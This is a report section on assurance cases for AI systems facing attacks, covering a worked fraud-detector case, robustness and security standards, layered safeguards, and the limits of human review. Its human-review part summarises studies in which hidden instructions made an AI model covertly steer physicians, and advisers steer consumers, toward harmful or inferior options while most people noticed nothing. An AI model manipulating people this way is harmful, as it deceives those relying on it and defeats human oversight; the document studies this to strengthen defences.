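Engineers in fields such as aviation and nuclear power justify this kind of decision with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts. A claim is a statement that is true or false, evidence is facts such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, a test on last year's payments supports a claim about next year's payments only if fraudsters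 keep using the same methods.

The FDA already encourages manufacturers to use assurance cases when they seek approval for medical devices, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024).

A weak assurance case can still look complete. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Systems and software assurance* (2022), defines the structure of these cases but sets no requirements for the quality of their contents. One remedy is to write doubts about the argument into the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) calls these doubts "defeaters" and treats an argument as incomplete while any remain unanswered.

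A case for an AI system also goes out of date faster. Traditional cases are based on the assumption that the system won't change after engineers approve it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues point out that many AI products depend on another company's language model, which can change without notice.

### A short case for a fraud detector

Suppose a bank wants to replace its fraud detector, which uses only each customer's own record, with a graph model that takes a vote among groups of accounts. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) suggests a general claim for any AI system, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes "without introducing unacceptable risks". The bank has to make this claim specific enough to check. The figures below are invented, except for the earlier estimate of $210 for a convincing fake account.

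| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A fraud ring that spends up to $2,100 on fake accounts gets at most 20% of its frauds past the detector |
| Threat model | The ring can open accounts and make payments, but sees only whether a payment went through |
| Test results | With ten fake accounts, the worst attack hid 42 of 300 frauds (14%); the testers knew the defence and worked for a month |
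| Certificate | For 180 of the 300 frauds, no six injected accounts can remove the flag |
| Remaining gaps | Payments from hijacked real accounts; fake accounts added slowly between certificates; frauds recorded as honest in the training data |
| Conditions for switching it off | An audit finds fake accounts around more than a quarter of frauds; fake accounts get cheaper; the bank retrains the model without repeating the tests |
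| Fallback | The old detector |

The claim allows for 20% because the 14% comes from a sample of 300 frauds, and the true rate for that attack could be as high as about 18%.

The certificate gives a weaker but more certain figure. It doesn't prove that 120 of the 300 frauds would still be caught, so any attack using six fake accounts could hide at most 40% of the sample. It can't establish the bank's claim that ten accounts could hide at most 20%. That claim depends on the testers having found nearly the best attack.

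Whether this is good enough depends on the alternative. Suppose the old detector misses 8% of frauds with or without fake accounts, because it ignores links. The new one misses 5% normally and 14% under attack. If a share q of frauds uses the attack, the new detector misses

5% + 9% × q

This is less than 8% as long as q is below one third. So the new detector is better today if few rings use fake accounts, but its advantage gives other rings a reason to start using them. The first condition for switching it off takes effect when q reaches a quarter, before the new detector becomes worse than the old one.

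The second condition matters because the budget is in dollars. If AI agents cut the price of a fake account to $111, as in the earlier estimate, $2,100 buys 18 accounts, and the test with ten accounts no longer supports the claim. The bank would have to test again or go back to the old detector.

### What the standards ask for

ISO/IEC 24029 is an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview of methods. Part 2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers mathematical proof. Part 3 covers statistical testing, and its 2025 draft was still under development in June 2026, according to ISO/IEC's status page.

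ETSI, a European standards organisation, sets out 13 security principles in *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025). The American non-profit MITRE maintains MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

| Document | What an organisation produces |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | A mathematical model of the network, an exact requirement, and a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result |
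| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | A justified list of changes the model should withstand, justified pass marks, test results, and repeat tests after launch |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | A threat analysis, an inventory of models and data, records of data sources, security tests, logs, and plans for incidents and recovery |
| MITRE ATLAS | Nothing compulsory; an organisation can use it to draw up a threat model |

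The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 is useful because it makes developers set and justify pass marks before the main tests, so a supplier that follows it can't pick a mark after seeing its model's results. Developers must also test changes separately and in meaningful combinations. However, the draft's general instructions start from the changes a system is "likely to encounter", and a fraud ring may choose changes that no ordinary customer would make. A bank would therefore also need to use the draft's separate clause on adversarial robustness.

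ETSI's standard requires ("shall") organisations to design their systems to withstand adversarial attacks and to test them before release, but only recommends ("should") that the testers be independent. It doesn't set an attack budget or a pass mark. The company that runs a system chooses the safeguards according to their cost and its own tolerance for risk, which is a weakness where customers or patients bear the harm.

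MITRE's ATLAS catalogue helps most with attacks on language models and AI agents, where it has grown fastest. EC-Council, a cybersecurity training company, counts 170 techniques and 57 case studies in it. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and that users can filter techniques by maturity to separate established threats from emerging ones. A bank would also need a description of how fraudsters behave, which MITRE provides in a separate framework called F3.

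### Safeguards outside the model

Goh and colleagues argue that no single measure can secure a language model in a hospital. They recommend independent layers of protection, so an attack that gets past one can still fail at the next. The same reasoning applies to banks and schools, although some layers suit one sector much better than another.

**Provenance checks** establish where data came from. ETSI's standard recommends recording at least the source of public training data and the date and time of collection, since developers will probably discover poisoning only after training, if at all. A developer with these records could have removed every link drawn from the *Cureus* article on bixonimania once the journal retracted it. Provenance checks can't show that a source is honest, so they do little against a fraud ring that makes real payments.

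**Limits on influence** stop new accounts or sources from counting fully at once. In the four-account example, suppose a new neighbour's weight rises evenly from 0 to 1 over 180 days. If k fake accounts each score 0.1 and have weight w, the mean is

(3.0 + 0.1kw) / (4 + kw)

The fraudster gets cleared when kw reaches 2.5. The table uses the earlier prices, $120 to obtain and set up each account and $30 a month to keep it active, and an assumed score of 0.1 for accounts of every age.

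| Age of the fake accounts | Weight of each | Accounts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1/6 | 15 | $2,250 |
| 90 days | 1/2 | 5 | $1,050 |
| 150 days | 5/6 | 3 | $810 |

Without the limit, three accounts with three months of activity would cost $630. A patient ring pays only $180 more with it, and the main benefit is that the bank has two more months to notice the accounts. The limit also weakens honest evidence from new customers. A bank could partly avoid this by letting new accounts raise suspicion immediately but lower it only slowly, but a ring could then get an honest customer blocked by linking suspicious new accounts to them.

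Limits on the number of attempts slow down an attacker who learns by trial and error. The winning team in the phishing contest needed 320 queries. At ten attempts a day, one account would take 32 days to make that many, but a group with 32 accounts could finish in a day. The limit therefore works only if the bank can tell that the accounts are linked.

**A second method** helps if the same attack doesn't fool both. Suppose 50 fake accounts make a graph model miss 31% of frauds, and a model that uses only customers' own records misses 40%. If the bank investigates whatever either model flags and their errors are independent, it misses 0.31 × 0.40, or about 12%. If the second model also misses every fraud that the graph model misses, the bank still misses 31%. The bank has to measure this overlap and investigate the false alarms from both models.

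The knowledge-graph screen for medical misinformation is a second method too, but it shares much of its literature with the models it checks.

**Monitoring** has to look for frauds that nobody has reported. ETSI's standard requires logs and recommends analysing them for signs of poisoning. The ISO/IEC draft requires regular tests on fresh data, more often where the risk is higher. Random checks alone won't be enough for fraud, because missed frauds are rare. In the earlier example with a million payments, the attack raised the number of missed frauds from 50 to 220. A random sample of 10,000 payments that the detector had cleared would contain, on average, about two missed frauds during the attack, up from 0.5 before it. Investigators would learn more by checking payments that involve new accounts or score just below the threshold.

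**Appeals** protect honest people whom a model or its defences wrongly flag. They work best when the person knows about the decision and can bring new evidence, as a customer with a blocked account usually can. They do little for an applicant who unknowingly loses a university place to a cheat. Fraudsters can appeal too, so reviewers should look at evidence the model didn't use. ETSI's standard recommends helping people affected by a security incident, but doesn't require a way to contest an individual decision.

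**Incident reporting** lets one organisation learn from an attack on another. MITRE (2024) set up a system for sharing AI incidents with partners that included Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare and FS-ISAC, which financial companies use to share information about threats. The system could fill some gaps in public databases, but not those left by attacks that nobody recognised.

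### Is human review enough?

Reviewers can correct only the cases they see. In most fraud systems, investigators see only the payments that the model flags, so if an attack makes the model clear a payment, investigators won't see it. Human review is more likely to catch the model's mistakes in medicine, where a doctor usually makes the final decision.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on that doctor. The researchers recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries and eight clinical disciplines, all with expertise in neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nerves. The physicians made diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases while talking to an AI model. Hidden instructions made the same model steer each physician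 towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

| Result | AI steering towards correct options | AI steering towards harmful options |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 (9%) | 190 of 225 (84%) |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |

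The study covered 2,485 decision points at which the AI had a target. After statistical adjustment, the harmful-decision rate differed by 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 43 to 51). More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 who made harmful decisions under the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians in the study suspected systematic manipulation.

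These numbers compare a harmful adviser with a helpful one, so they don't show how much worse the physicians did than they would have alone. The attacker also controlled the model's instructions throughout the conversation. A dishonest supplier could do that, but one false paper in a database gives an attacker much less control. No patient's life depended on the answers, which may have made the physicians less careful.

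Even so, the physicians avoided the harmful option only about half the time. Giving an expert the final say is worthwhile, but it seems insufficient as the only safeguard.

Physicians do better against advice that is merely poor. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Across the records of 6,928 patients, the AI's recommendations had been better overall than doctors' original decisions, but they were much less reliable in complex cases like these. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed the AI.

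The difference may be that this AI gave recommendations without trying to persuade anyone, whereas Barrit and colleagues' model could answer objections and adapt its argument to the physician. The two studies also used different cases and measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to treat evidence that doctors catch accidental errors as evidence that they catch attacks.

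Scepticism about AI doesn't seem to be much protection either. In the first experiment of *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of the physicians' attitude to AI or view of its reliability.

Ordinary consumers may be no harder to mislead. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people, published in *PNAS*, in which some AI advisers secretly promoted inferior options. In the financial scenarios, participants' preferences shifted towards those options by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79–87% called the misleading advisers helpful. The scenarios involved purchases such as fitness trackers, so they provide little evidence about trained bank investigators. They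 are more relevant to a bank that relies on customers to confirm unusual payments.

Working conditions can further weaken doctors' review of AI recommendations. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) argues that doctors can't keep checking every recommendation as the number of recommendations grows, and that errors become harder to notice as systems improve. It also found that AI assistance significantly improved generalist physicians' treatment plans for specialist-level cases, so a hospital that removed the AI to avoid manipulation would lose that benefit.

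The law may also discourage doctors from disagreeing with an AI. Doctors who reject an AI's advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, according to research reported by Bettelheim (2026) in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* tested a related question with a fictional case where a patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on a chemotherapy dose. A doctor who suspects that an AI has been manipulated but can't prove it may find it legally safer to follow its advice.

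Hospitals can still make review more independent. A doctor could record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's, or a second doctor could decide without seeing it. Goh and colleagues recommend requiring human approval for consequential actions, such as changing a patient's medication list. Approval prevents an AI agent from acting alone, but it helps only if the reviewer has information the attacker hasn't influenced.

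If an organisation counts human oversight as a safeguard, ETSI's standard requires it to verify the technical measures that support that oversight. A bank could also test its reviewers by adding known fraud cases to their work, each with a persuasive AI explanation of why it is harmless. The bank should report the share they catch in its assurance case.

### How often do organisations test for attacks?

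Evidence on actual practice is limited. The survey by Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues included too few people from finance or education to estimate how common any practice is in those sectors.

*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* reviews published tests, which are a poor guide to what hospitals do before they buy a product. It also classifies several tests with adversarial prompts as unlike real-world use because they involve intentional misrepresentation. That classification is fair for ordinary clinical work, but an attacker would try to misrepresent information intentionally.

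Cunningham and Dotter thank Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group and HCA Healthcare, among others, for helping to develop ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks. They thank no school, university or exam board. Contributing to ATLAS shows interest in the subject, but it doesn't show that a bank has tried those attacks on its own fraud detector. None of this evidence gives a reliable rate of testing for hospitals, banks or schools.
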